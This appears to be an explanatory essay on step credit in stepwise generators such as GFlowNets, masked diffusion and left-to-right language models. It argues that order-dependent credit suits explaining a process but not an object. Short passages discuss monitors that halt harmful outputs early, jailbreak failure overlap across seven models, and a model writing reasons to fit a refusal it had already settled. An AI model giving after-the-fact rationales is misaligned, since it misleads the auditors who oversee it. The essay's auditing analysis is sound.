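# Order-dependent step credit in generative models: explaining the process or explaining the object

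## What step credit is and why construction order changes it

Step credit is the share of some property of a finished object that an analyst assigns to one step in making it. It applies to generative models that build objects piece by piece. A chemistry model adds fragments to a molecule until the molecule is complete, and a language model appends tokens (words or parts of words) until the text ends. Each addition is a construction step, and the construction order is the sequence in which the model fixes the object's parts. If the molecule turns out to be toxic, or the text contains a false claim, an analyst can use step credit to state numerically how much of that result they attribute to each step.

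A step's credit often depends on the construction order. Two models that build the same object in different orders can produce it with the same probability, yet one part of it can get most of the credit under the first model and very little under the second. Anyone who audits a model, examining it and reporting in writing what it does and why, must know what such a difference means. If the auditor traces a harmful output to one step, developers will look for the problem there, whether or not that is the right place.

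### Three kinds of stepwise generator

Most language models generate text in a fixed order. *Continuous diffusion language models* (Dieleman, 2026) describes modern language models as mostly autoregressive, meaning that they produce one token at a time and predict each from the tokens before it. GPT, Claude and Qwen all do this from left to right, according to The Decoder's *ByteDance's "iLLaDA" is a diffusion language model that keeps up with Qwen2.5*. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for training such models on mathematics problems, describes the process in a form that also suits other generators. The state is the prompt plus every token so far, each action appends one more token, and the score comes only when the text is complete. Every state before the last is a partial object, meaning that only some of its parts are fixed. A left-to-right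 model can reach a given partial text by only one route, because it adds tokens in the order they appear. The possible histories therefore form a tree whose branches never rejoin.

A GFlowNet (generative flow network) is a model trained to build objects step by step, so that each finished object appears with probability proportional to its reward. Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* with drug discovery in mind, where a laboratory wants a varied batch of promising molecules and not just the top scorer. A molecule is a graph, and the same graph can be built by adding its pieces in many different orders. *GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues, 2021) therefore represents partial objects as points in a network where several paths may lead to the same point. Bengio, Jain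 and colleagues prove that a sampler that treats this network as a tree draws each molecule with probability proportional to its reward times the number of paths to it. Large molecules have exponentially more paths, so the sampler draws them too often relative to small ones.

GFlowNet training corrects for the number of routes to each object, but it does not determine how the model divides probability among them. *On the Generation Order in GFlowNets* (Gritsaev, Katasonov and colleagues, 2026) describes this freedom in terms of a "backward policy", a rule for taking finished objects apart that sets how likely each construction order is. Each valid backward policy has exactly one matching policy for building the objects, and all of these building policies produce the same target distribution. A designer can prescribe left-to-right construction, leave the order random, or have the model learn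 an order.

A masked diffusion model starts from blank positions and fills them in over several rounds. Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, split each round into selecting some of the blank positions and then filling each with a token from the model's predicted distribution. The plain version selects positions at random. Adaptive versions use the model's own predictions, for instance by first filling the position with the largest gap in probability between the two most likely tokens. The order is then set during generation and can differ between outputs. Hong, Lee and Ye (2026), in *Unifying Masked Diffusion Models with Various Generation Orders and Beyond*, show that left-to-right models and random-order masked diffusion models belong to one mathematical family, whose members differ in the schedule that governs which positions tend to be filled first.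 *From Interface to Inference* (2026) reports that masked diffusion models have grown from 7 billion to 100 billion parameters, and *Adaptive Order Policies for Masked Diffusion* (2026) lists text, protein design and drug discovery among their uses.

### Expected score and step credit

The number f(x) measures the property of the finished object x. It could be a toxicity reading, or 1 if a checker flags the object and 0 if not. Since f applies only to finished objects, crediting a step also requires a number for partial objects. We use the expected score V(s), which is the average of f over the ways this model would complete the partial object s, weighted by the probability of each completion. In practice, one estimates V(s) from rollouts, which are completions sampled from the model starting at s. At the beginning, V(empty) is the average of f over everything the model produces. At the end,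 V(x) equals f(x) because there is nothing left to complete.

V in this definition is the average score of the completions reachable from a partial object. It differs from the "flow" that a GFlowNet learns for each partial object, which measures how much probability passes through that object, though the original GFlowNet paper notes that the two are related.

Step t turns the partial object s_(t−1) into s_t. Its credit is the change in expected score:

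c_t = V(s_t) − V(s_(t−1))

In reinforcement learning, this quantity is called the advantage, at least when the only reward comes at the end, as it does here. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) describes it as the expected benefit of keeping a step compared with letting the model choose again from the same point. The comparison is with the model's average behaviour at that point, not with leaving the step out, so a step the model would almost always take gets almost no credit, however much the result depends on it.

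Now add up the credits of all T steps. Each intermediate expected score occurs twice, once with a plus sign as the end of one step and once with a minus sign as the start of the following one, and these cancel. What remains is

c_1 + c_2 + … + c_T = f(x) − V(empty)

The credits thus add up to this object's score minus the model's average score, V(empty). Two models with the same output distribution have the same V(empty), so their credits for any given object have the same total. Construction order can only change how that total divides among the steps.

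Credit is normally divided unevenly among steps, even with a single fixed order. When Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated the credits of reasoning steps on a set of competition mathematics problems, most steps showed little or no gain over the step before. Their printed sample solution has one critical step, after which the model always finishes correctly. *BRIAR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains this pattern for scores that are either 0 or 1. Before the model takes a step, the credit that the step will earn averages zero over the possible outcomes, so V is a martingale. The squared credits, summed over the steps and averaged over the model's outputs, equal a fixed amount, V(empty) × (1 − V(empty)). Once V reaches 0 or 1, later steps earn no credit.

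### One object, two orders

Consider an object with two optional parts, A and B. A checker flags the object (f = 1) only if it has both. The model produces both parts with probability 0.18, only A and only B with probability 0.02 each, and neither with probability 0.78. Each part therefore appears with probability 0.20, but when one is present, the other is present with probability 0.90.

Suppose first that the model settles part A and then part B, and that it has just produced an object with both.

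- Before the first step, V(empty) = 0.18, the overall rate of flagged objects.
- The model includes A with probability 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.20. Once A is in, B follows with probability 0.18 / 0.20 = 0.90. The expected score has risen to 0.90, and A earns 0.90 − 0.18 = 0.72.
- When B goes in as well, the flag is certain. B earns 1 − 0.90 = 0.10.

The sum is 0.82, which is 1 − 0.18, as it should be.

A second model decides whether to include B before it decides on A. The probabilities are symmetric in the two parts, so it includes B with probability 0.20 and then adds A with probability 0.90. B's credit is now 0.72 and A's is 0.10, the reverse of their shares in the first model. The object and the output distribution are the same in both models, so someone who saw only finished objects could not tell the models apart, however many they saw.

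In four runs out of five, the first model leaves A out. The flag is then impossible, so V drops from 0.18 to 0 and the decision on A receives a credit of −0.18. The average credit for that decision is 0.20 × 0.72 − 0.80 × 0.18 = 0, consistent with the result of Yang and colleagues. Their budget of squared credit is 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.1476 for either model, and whichever decision comes first uses 0.1296 of it, or about 88 per cent. Because A and B nearly always occur together, the first decision leaves little uncertainty for the second to remove.

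The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is a standard way to assign shares that do not depend on any one order. It is a part's added contribution, averaged equally over all orders in which the parts could be added. Applying it to a model's score requires a value for every subset of the parts. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, use the expected score when only the parts in that subset are known. In the example, the empty set has value 0.18, A and B each have 0.90 alone, and the two together have 1. Part A adds 0.72 if it comes first and 0.10 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is (0.72 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.41, and B's is the same.

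| How the credit is computed | Share of A | Share of B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that settles A first | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Model that settles B first | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Shapley value | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.82 |

The formal case for using the Shapley value to divide a score among parts is strong because, as Frye and colleagues recount, it is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total. They combine linearly when scores do. A part that never changes the value gets nothing, and two parts that always change the value by the same amount get equal shares. Contributions taken in one fixed order meet every condition but the last. That condition applies in the example, since A alone and B alone are each worth 0.90, and both single-order rows of the table violate it.

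### Whether real models behave like the example

The example needs two generators that build in different orders but produce the same output distribution. For GFlowNets, the result about backward policies guarantees that such pairs exist. For masked diffusion, Kim and colleagues give the corresponding argument. If the model's predictions for blank positions are all exactly right, filling one position at a time in any order produces the same distribution, because each order factors the same joint probability in a different way. With A and B, the probability of having both is 0.20 × 0.90 whichever comes first.

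Trained models fall short of that ideal, sometimes far short. Kim and colleagues ran the same small masked diffusion model on Sudoku puzzles with different rules for choosing the next cell. It solved 6.88 per cent of them with random selection and 89.49 per cent with the margin rule. Gritsaev and colleagues trained GFlowNets on strings whose last symbols are checksums of the first ones. All ten training runs converged when the model had to fill in the first symbols before the checksums. After the researchers swapped seven pairs of positions in that order, only one run in ten converged. In cases like these, changing the order also changes the outputs, so a difference in step credit between two models may come from the order or from the outputs.

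Even when a model's predictions are perfect, the probability of producing a given object can change if the sampled tokens determine the order. *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility* (2026) describes a widely used rule of this sort. The model draws a candidate token for every blank position, keeps only the candidate to which it gave the highest probability, and blanks the rest again. For each of parts A and B, "leave out" starts with probability 0.80 and "include" with 0.20, so the model always keeps a "leave out" candidate over an "include" one. It can include a part first only if both candidates are "include", which has probability 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04. It then includes the other part with probability 0.90, so it produces both parts with probability 0.04 × 0.90 = 0.036, a fifth of the original 0.18. This changes V(empty), so the credits for a flagged object add up to 0.964 instead of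 0.82.

But none of this applies to the clean case, in which the outputs agree exactly and the shares still swap. Someone could reasonably call that an error of the method. The checker treats A and B alike, the finished object doesn't show which came first, and a sound account of why it has its flag should presumably not give A seven times B's share on one model and the reverse on the other. Someone could also reasonably call the swap a fact about the two generators, because the chance of a flag really did jump from 18 to 90 per cent when A went in on the first model and when B went in on the second. Which view is right depends on whether the shares are meant to describe the object or the process that made it.

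## Why order dependence is a defect for one target and not for the other

The swapped shares of A and B are a problem for object credit but not for process credit. Process credit is step credit used to explain how this model, in its own order, produced the object. Object credit is used to explain what in the finished object gives it the property, regardless of how the object was produced. A share of 0.72 for part A can therefore be right as process credit and wrong as object credit.

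### The argument

1. If a change leaves the thing to be explained as it was, a correct explanation of it should stay the same.
2. If a change alters the thing to be explained, a correct explanation may change with it.
3. Building the same object in a different order leaves the object as it was.
4. Building the same object in a different order alters the process.

Suppose an auditor reports the two models' figures for A, 0.72 and 0.10, as object credit. By premises 1 and 3, at most one figure can be correct, and nothing about the object gives a reason to prefer either. Order dependence therefore refutes the method as an account of the object. If the auditor instead reports the figures as process credit, premises 2 and 4 remove the objection, because the figures describe two different processes. Order dependence still does not prove that the figures are correct as process credit.

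The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon drew a similar distinction in *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World* (1984). Etiological explanations account for an event by the causal history that led to it, while constitutive explanations account for a phenomenon by the mechanisms that make it up. An etiological explanation of the pressure in a gas cylinder would describe someone pumping the gas in. A constitutive explanation would describe molecules striking the walls, and it would be the same however the gas got there. Similarly, explaining why a run ended in a flagged object requires a history, while explaining why the object trips the checker requires a description of its make-up. Salmon's distinction supports having two targets, but it gives no reason to think that either kind of explanation can be divided into numerical shares.

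### Whether the premises hold

Premise 1 holds only if the question stays fixed along with the object. Someone may ask why an object has a flag when an empty object would have none, or why it has a flag when this model's outputs usually have none. Those questions can have different answers for the same object. This matters because the expected score V depends on the model. For example, a third model might include A with probability 0.50 and, independently, B with probability 0.10. For an object with both parts, V starts at 0.05, then rises to 0.10 if A is added first or to 0.50 if B is added first. The Shapley values are then (0.05 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.275 for A and (0.45 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.675 for B, whereas the earlier models gave 0.41 to each.

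So the Shapley value of the expected score does not depend on construction order, but it does depend on the model. Read strictly, premise 1 also rules it out as an account of the object alone, because it explains the object relative to what a particular model tends to produce. An auditor who wants shares that depend only on the object and the checker needs the as-is score, which is the property measured on the partial object itself, with missing parts left out or replaced by a baseline. In the example, the as-is score is 0 for the empty object and for either part alone, and 1 for both parts together, so each part's Shapley value is 0.50, whichever model built the object.

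Premise 2 only permits process credit to differ between processes. Differing is not enough to make a number process credit, since random numbers would also differ. The value 0.72 is correct for the model that settles A first because that model's chance of producing a flagged object rose by 0.72 at that step. Process credit also doesn't have to change whenever the order does. If the score is a sum of separate contributions from statistically independent parts, each part gets the same credit in every order.

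Premise 3 looks obvious for a molecule, since the same graph is the same molecule. It is easier to go wrong with text, because the order of the words is part of the text but the order in which the model filled the positions is not. In a left-to-right language model these two orders coincide, so an auditor can easily mistake a fact about when the model fixed a word for a fact about where the word stands. Premise 3 still holds when a new order changes what a trained model tends to produce, as in the Sudoku experiment, because any particular finished grid is the same grid whatever order it was filled in.

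### One output distribution, many processes

Premise 4 has formal support from the theory of GFlowNets, where many building policies, one for each valid backward policy, sample the same distribution. The reason is short. Write p(x) for the target probability of object x. The matching policy follows a complete construction history of x with probability

P(history) = p(x) × P_B(history | x)

where P_B(history | x) is the probability that the backward policy takes x apart along that history in reverse. For each object, the backward probabilities of all its histories sum to 1, so the total probability of building x is p(x) whatever the backward policy.

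Gritsaev and colleagues describe a common training loss, trajectory balance, that penalises the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides of this equation (with a learned constant, because p is known only up to scale). The loss is zero for every valid backward policy paired with its matching building policy, so minimising it gets the outputs right without selecting an order.

Suppose that in the example the backward policy removes B before A with probability q, regardless of the object. The matching model settles A first with probability q and B first otherwise. It produces both parts with probability q × 0.18 + (1 − q) × 0.18 = 0.18. Each q from 0 to 1 gives a different process with the same output probabilities, and the two models in the earlier example are the cases q = 0 and q = 1.

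A backward policy can also depend on the object. Suppose it removes B first from an object that has both parts, and in all other cases undoes the decision on A first. The matching model has three possible opening moves:

- It includes A, with probability 0.18, and then always includes B.
- It includes B, with probability 0.02, and then always leaves A out.
- It decides against B, with probability 0.80, and then includes A with probability 0.025.

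The frequencies of the four possible objects are unchanged: 0.18 for both parts, 0.02 for A alone, 0.02 for B alone and 0.78 for neither. But now the flag is certain once A is included, so A's credit is 1 − 0.18 = 0.82 and B's is 0. The original A-first model also settled A and then B when producing this object, but there A's credit was 0.72 and B's was 0.10.

Process credit can therefore differ between two models that have the same outputs and that built the object in the same order. Besides a log of the construction order, the auditor needs to know how this model would have continued from each partial object.

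### Order weights and the symmetry condition

The Shapley value and single-order credit belong to one family. The members differ only in their order weights, the probabilities that the analyst gives to the possible orders when averaging contributions. Frye and colleagues call the members asymmetric Shapley values. With w(π) for the weight on order π, and v(S) for the value of having just the parts in S, part i receives

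share of i = Σ_π w(π) × [v(parts up to and including i in π) − v(parts before i in π)]

Weighting all orders equally gives the Shapley value. If one order has all the weight, each part receives what it adds in that order. In the example, a weight of q on "A first" gives A a share of 0.10 + 0.62q and B a share of 0.72 − 0.62q.

Putting all the weight on the model's own order gives process credit, provided that v(S) is the expected score V that the model had at each partial object along the way. Frye and colleagues instead use the average score over the data, given the parts in S. The two values agree if the model chooses which part to settle before it draws that part's content, and then draws the content with the correct conditional probability. They disagree for the model with three opening moves, where including A first already shows that B will follow. For A, the credit calculated from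 the outputs would be 0.72, while the process credit is 0.82.

Frye and colleagues also take their orders from assumptions about causation in the world, whereas a stepwise generator's order is the sequence of steps the machine took. In one experiment they trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They gave equal weight to all orders in which age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight features, on the ground that these four are causal ancestors of features such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3 per cent of the model's accuracy, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and hours worked. The analyst has to assume the causal order, and assuming a link that has no effect can still change the shares.

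*Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) recounts a theorem by the game theorist Robert Weber that shows exactly what we give up by allowing unequal weights. A rule is an average over orders, for some set of order weights, if and only if it meets four conditions. Three are the conditions on the Shapley value that single-order credit also meets. The fourth is monotonicity, which implies that no part gets a negative share if adding parts never lowers the value.

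Frye and colleagues list only the first three, which are not enough. If the order with A first has a "weight" of 2 and the order with B first has a "weight" of −1, A gets 2 × 0.72 − 0.10 = 1.34 and B gets 2 × 0.10 − 0.72 = −0.52. The shares still sum to 0.82 and the other two conditions hold, but B's share is negative even though adding B always raises the expected score. Monotonicity excludes such cases.

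The Shapley value meets all of these conditions and also symmetry, the equal-shares condition that single-order credit violates. Whether order dependence is a defect therefore depends on whether symmetry is appropriate. Symmetry refers only to v, a table with one number for each set of parts, which does not include which part the model settled first. Symmetry is reasonable if the table contains everything relevant to the question.

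Lloyd Shapley once made that assumption explicit. *Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value* (2024) reports that a version of his work from two years before the well-known 1953 publication opens with an axiom that the value depends only on the characteristic function, game theorists' name for v, and not on the finer economic or engineering structure of the situation. According to the paper, the axiom looks bizarre to modern readers because theorists came to identify a game with its characteristic function and so had no need to state it. The axiom suits object credit, where the construction history is finer structure that should make no difference, but process credit is meant to explain that history, which the axiom discards before the calculation starts.

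Shapley described his value, which averages equally over all orders, as an a priori assessment "based on either ignorance or disregard of the social organization of the players". *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2022) quotes this description and attributes it to "A Value for n-Person Games", his chapter in the second volume of *Contributions to the Theory of Games* (1953). Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, likewise defines the value as an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects. Shapley was writing about people who bargain, but the comparison with fragments of a molecule is close because he describes a coalition that admits its members one at a time, in random order.

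An auditor may weight all orders equally for two different reasons. An auditor who cannot find out the order may average over all orders, and should then say that this is why. An auditor who wants object credit may know the order but disregard it because it is irrelevant to the question. Neither reason applies to an auditor who knows the order and wants to explain the process.

Christiansen (2023), in *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions*, seems to say the opposite. He considers switching on the numerical inputs of a function one after another and crediting each with the resulting change. The credits depend on how the inputs are numbered, which he calls an "adverse property". He observes that no order is theoretically preferable and arrives at the average over all orders. This is right for his subject, because a mathematical function has no history and any order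 for switching on its inputs comes from the analyst.

A construction order, however, does not depend on how the parts are labelled. If part A is renamed "part 7", it is still the part that the model settled first, and its credit is still 0.72. Relabelling the parts does not change the credit, so process credit passes the test that the procedure with numbered inputs fails. Christiansen's argument applies to orders that come from labels. An auditor who calculates "process credit" in alphabetical order, or in the order in which a file lists the parts, makes the mistake he describes.

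### A precedent: explaining the model or the data

Researchers who use Shapley values to explain predictions have had a similar dispute. Their parts are input features, such as an applicant's income and age, and they disagreed about how to define v. In the observational approach, the value of a set of features is the average prediction over cases that share the known values, so a feature also carries information about others that correlate with it. In the interventional approach, the analyst sets the known features and draws the rest independently of them, which breaks the correlations. Critics of the observational approach objected that it gives credit to features the model never uses, while critics of the interventional approach objected that it tests the model on impossible inputs.

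Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, replied that each approach is right for its own target. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, deliberately leaving out body mass index. The interventional values gave body mass index no credit, while the observational values gave it some because it correlates with features the model uses. Crediting body mass index is an error when explaining what the model computes, but it may be useful when checking whether the model relies indirectly on something its designers meant to exclude.

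They then tried both approaches on two tasks. In the first, a bank's applicants want to know what they would have to change to get a loan. The researchers trained a logistic regression on data from a peer-to-peer lender, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and reset up to ten features to their averages, one by one. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. In the second task, a biologist wants to know which genes affect the response to a cancer drug. The researchers took real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick only a few genes from each correlated group. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one.

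The loan result is weaker evidence than it looks. In a linear model, a feature's interventional value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, and resetting the feature to the average changes the model's output by exactly that amount. The interventional ranking was therefore almost certain to do better, so the result clearly shows what the value measures but is not an independent test. The gene result is more informative because neither approach is defined in terms of the 40 true genes, though it rests on one simulated, linear response.

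The resolution of the dispute also applies to stepwise generators. The target has to be chosen first, because a feature of a method that is an error for one target can be useful for another. The details don't transfer well, however. Chen and colleagues vary v but always average equally over all orders, so their experiments provide no evidence about order weights. Their labels would also mislead. They recommend the observational value, which is a conditional average, for being true to the data. The expected score V is also a conditional average, but it is taken over the generator's own distribution, so it describes the model. A reader who followed their advice to use interventional values to explain a model would therefore compute the wrong quantity for process credit.

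### Whether the model's order is only a convention

A reader could accept all this and still doubt that a construction order deserves so much weight. The model might settle A before B because a programmer listed the parts alphabetically. The 0.72 would then reflect the programmer's list, and calling it an explanation seems odd.

But a construction order that was chosen arbitrarily is still a fact about the process. People in Britain drive on the left by convention, yet any explanation of a head-on collision there has to mention which side each car was on. Construction order also measurably affects training. In the checksum experiments of Gritsaev and colleagues, training with the original order took 8,575 iterations on average. Exchanging one pair of positions raised that to 13,475, although all ten runs still converged. With three pairs exchanged, seven of ten runs converged. When the backward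 policy chose uniformly among the removable parts, so that the network had to learn many orders at once, none converged. These results concern how hard the network's predictions are to learn, and they don't show that any particular share of credit is correct. They do show that the order is a functional part of the model, and some models even learn their own order.

The objection does limit what an auditor may infer. If A has a large process credit, the chance of a flag jumps when this model adds A, so a monitor that inspects partial objects should raise its alarm at that step. Developers cannot infer from the credit that A is more dangerous than B, or that they should look out for A in a model that builds objects in another order.

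Some models choose the order at random for each object. If the model in the example settles A first in half of its runs, regardless of which object results, then the process credit of A, averaged over the runs that produce both parts, is 0.41, which is the Shapley value. The equal weights here are the frequencies with which the model uses the two orders, not a sign that the order is unknown or disregarded. Each run still has its own order, and the part that came first in that run gets a credit of 0.72, so the auditor has to decide whether to explain a single run or the model's behavior across runs.

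### Whether shares exist at all when parts interact

A more radical objection is that there may be no correct shares for either order or averaging to find. The biologist Richard Lewontin made this case about genes and environment in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974). If two men build a wall by laying bricks side by side, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare their contributions by the volumes of mortar and brick. The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), traced the difference to how causes combine. When two forces act on a body, each has its own effect and the effects add, so we can say how much of the acceleration is due to each. When causes don't combine this way, there may be no answer to how much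 each contributed.

The flag in the example is like the mortar-and-bricks case. Under the as-is score, A and B each do nothing alone but together produce the whole effect. Giving each part 0.50 is applying a rule of division, because no measurement of the object could have given 0.60 and 0.40 instead.

Rules that ignore the construction order can still divide credit differently. Herin and colleagues study the proportional value, which for two parts divides the total in proportion to what each adds alone. In the model with independent parts, A adds 0.05 alone and B adds 0.45, so the proportional value splits the total of 0.95 into 0.095 for A and 0.855 for B, while the Shapley value gives them 0.275 and 0.675. Herin and colleagues also compared the Shapley value with a rule built on the proportional value, using each to divide the variation in a simulated robot arm's reach among eight correlated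 inputs. The length of the first segment ranked first under both rules, with 35.4 per cent under the Shapley value and 48 per cent under the other, but the next two inputs swapped ranks.

For object credit, I think one has to concede that equal averaging is a convention when parts interact, and that premise 1 does not single it out. Premise 1 requires only that a convention for dividing an effect among the parts of an object not depend on facts that are not about the object. Single-order credit fails this requirement. The Shapley value of the as-is score meets it, and also treats alike two parts that play the same role. That is a good reason to adopt it, though the shares it assigns are still a matter of convention.

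Process credit is less exposed to this objection because calculating it doesn't require deciding how to split the joint effect of A and B. The figure 0.72 is how much one model's probability of a flag rose when A was included during one run. The objection applies again if the auditor divides 0.72 by the total of 0.82 and reports that A is responsible for 88 per cent of the flag. A's credit is that large only because this model nearly always adds B afterwards, and a percentage of responsibility hides that dependence. The auditor can defend the narrower claim that including A raised this model's chance of a flag from 18 to 90 per cent.

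## Choosing the target from the audit question

Clients usually ask an auditor why something went wrong or what they should change, and the auditor has to work out whether process credit or object credit would answer the question. In most cases, the auditor can decide by checking whether the answer would change if another generator had built the same object in another order. If so, the target is process credit. Otherwise it is object credit, provided the question needs step credit at all.

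### Applying the test

1. Write down the question together with the decision that depends on it. "Which part is responsible?" is too vague. "Which part should the chemist replace?" and "After which step should the software halt the run?" are specific enough.
2. Keep the finished object and the checker as they are, and imagine a second generator that produces the same objects equally often but builds them in another order.
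3. Work out whether the correct answer would be different for that generator.
4. If only part of the answer would be different, split the question and choose a target for each part.

Step 3 is about the correct answer to the client's question, not the numbers a method returns. If it were about those numbers, every order-dependent method would qualify as a measure of the process simply because its numbers change. The imagined generator needs the same output distribution so that only the process differs. The auditor should also imagine a generator that builds the object in the same order but would have continued differently along the way, like the model with three opening moves.

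### Which part makes the object hazardous

Suppose the A-first generator has produced an object with both parts, and the client asks whether it is hazardous and which part makes it so. The checker alone answers the first question. The second requires object credit, because a toxic molecule is equally toxic whichever fragment the software added first. Tools that explain predictions about molecules also work on the finished structure. Here the combination triggers the flag, so the Shapley value of the as-is score is 0.50 for each part.

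Process credit would mislead the client here. A laboratory that reads 0.72 for A and 0.10 for B might add A to its list of dangerous fragments and clear B. If it received the same molecule from a B-first generator, it would do the reverse. For the model with three opening moves, B's process credit is exactly 0, although the object would have no flag without B.

### Which part to edit

The client now wants to save the object by changing one part. This is again a question about the object, and the auditor can answer it by removing A and running the checker, then restoring A, removing B and running the checker again. Either edit alone removes the flag.

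An auditor who ranked the parts by process credit would recommend removing A and might dismiss B as a minor contributor. That would be a mistake if A is the fragment that makes the drug work, because removing B would then be the only edit worth making. B's process credit is only 0.10 because the A-first model nearly always adds B once A is in, but this has no bearing on what happens when a chemist removes B.

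### Where a check could have stopped it

The client wants to inspect partial objects and halt bad runs early to prevent more flagged objects. The right place for the check depends on whether A or B goes in first, so the target is process credit. In 100 runs of the A-first generator, a check that halts whenever A goes in stops 20 on average. Of these, 18 would have been flagged and 2 would have ended harmlessly with A alone. The check misses no flagged objects, because no object is flagged without A. In the B-first generator, the early check has to halt runs when B goes in.

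Object credit gives each part 0.50 in both generators, so the client cannot use it to decide where to put the check. If the client guessed B in the A-first generator, the check would halt runs only once the object was complete. At that point, the original checker can reject the 18 flagged objects and keep the 2 harmless ones. An early check is worth losing those two only if finishing an object takes substantial resources, or if someone may see or use it before it is finished.

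The credit in a flagged run does not by itself show how good a check would be. The share of halted runs that would have ended in a flag is the expected score V after the step, 0.90 here, and not the credit of 0.72. The auditor also has to know how often the model reaches that point. The models from the earlier examples differ a great deal in both respects:

| Generator | Check halts the run when | Runs halted | Share of those heading for a flag |
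|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated parts, A first | A goes in | 20% | 90% |
| Correlated parts, B first | B goes in | 20% | 90% |
| Three opening moves | A goes in at the first step | 18% | 100% |
| Independent parts, A first | A goes in | 50% | 10% |
| Independent parts, B first | B goes in | 10% | 50% |

None of these checks misses a flagged object. But if the parts are independent and A comes first, the client would have to discard nine harmless runs for every bad one it stopped. The client can anticipate this from the process credits, since A gets only 0.05 and B gets 0.90 at the last step. The construction order can therefore determine whether a useful early check exists.

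Language-model services face the same choice because they often show text while the model is still producing it. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained a monitor that reads each new token along with the prompt and the text so far, and stops the response once it has classed a set number of tokens as harmful. It reached a macro F1 score of at least 0.95 after reading 18 per cent of the tokens on average. (The F1 score falls with both false alarms and misses, and the macro version averages it over harmful and harmless responses.) In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) instead trained five classifiers on complete responses and then tested them on only the beginnings. After 30 per cent of the tokens, the classifiers' scores for ranking harmful responses above harmless ones were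 about 85 to 95 per cent of their full-response scores.

Both groups measured how well a partial text predicts the score of the finished one, which is what V describes, but neither computed step credit. Their results are less reassuring for a working service than they look, because the share of false alarms depends on how common harmful responses are. About 44 per cent of the responses in the dataset of Li and colleagues are harmful, compared with 3.66 per cent in that of Mishra and colleagues. If a monitor caught 95 per cent of harmful responses and wrongly stopped 5 per cent of harmless ones, about 6 per cent of its alarms would be false in the first dataset and about 58 per cent in the second. Mishra and colleagues did not run their classifiers as a monitor that stops responses, so they don't report how many safe answers it would block. Both studies used models that write from left to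 right, for which the first third of the text is also the first third of the process, whereas a masked diffusion model might fix that part of the text last.

### Whether the stated reason came before the decision

A model writes a credit assessment that gives three sentences of reasons and ends with "refuse". The client asks whether the model reached its decision after the reasons or wrote the reasons to fit a decision it had already made. A masked diffusion model could generate "refuse" first, fill in the reasons afterwards, and still produce the same text. The answer depends on the order in which the model generated the text, so the target is process credit.

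For this question, the score should be 1 if the text ends in a refusal and 0 otherwise. Suppose a left-to-right model, before it has written any of its reasons, would refuse in 95 per cent of completions. The reasons and the verdict then share a total credit of 0.05, even though the reasons come first on the page. Object credit would not show this. It could show that the reasons support the refusal well, since they are good reasons, and an auditor might then certify them as deliberation when the model wrote them to justify a nearly settled outcome.

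However, the reasons can receive low credit even if the refusal depends on them completely. If the model produces the same reasons every time, the refusal is predictable from the start. Process credit shows when the outcome became predictable. To find out whether the outcome depended on the reasons, the auditor also has to replace them and let the model continue, as resampling studies of stated reasons do.

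### Whether two generators share a fault

A company owns both the A-first and the B-first generator and wants to know whether they have the same fault. If the fault is a tendency to produce flagged objects, the order is irrelevant and the target is object credit. Both generators put A and B together in 18 per cent of their outputs, but process credit would suggest two separate problems, one with A and one with B, and might lead two teams to work on different repairs.

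Object credit alone isn't enough for this comparison, because the shares from the as-is score are the same whichever generator built the object. The shares show that the fault consists of the pair A and B, but the auditor must also count how often each generator produces that pair. The model with independent parts produces it in only 5 per cent of its outputs, so it has the same fault to a much smaller degree.

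Counting requires many outputs from each generator, as a study by Mishra and colleagues illustrates. They gave 6,000 prompts to seven openly available language models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and used another model to judge whether each response complied with a malicious request. At least one model failed on 509 prompts, but all seven failed on only 18 of these (3.5 per cent). Some faults were common to a family, with all three Gemma models and no others failing on 43 prompts.

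These figures suggest that the models mostly have different faults, but each model gave only one response per prompt, and chance can make the overlap look small. Suppose seven identical models each failed half the time on certain prompts. All seven would fail on fewer than 1 per cent of the prompts on which at least one failed. All the models in the study also write from left to right, so construction order cannot explain any differences between them.

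If the company wants to repair a common fault inside each generator, it also needs to know where the fault arises, which does require process credit.

### What an affected person is owed

When someone is refused a loan or a contract by an automated system, they may be entitled to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on what such an explanation must contain. A mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. She relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

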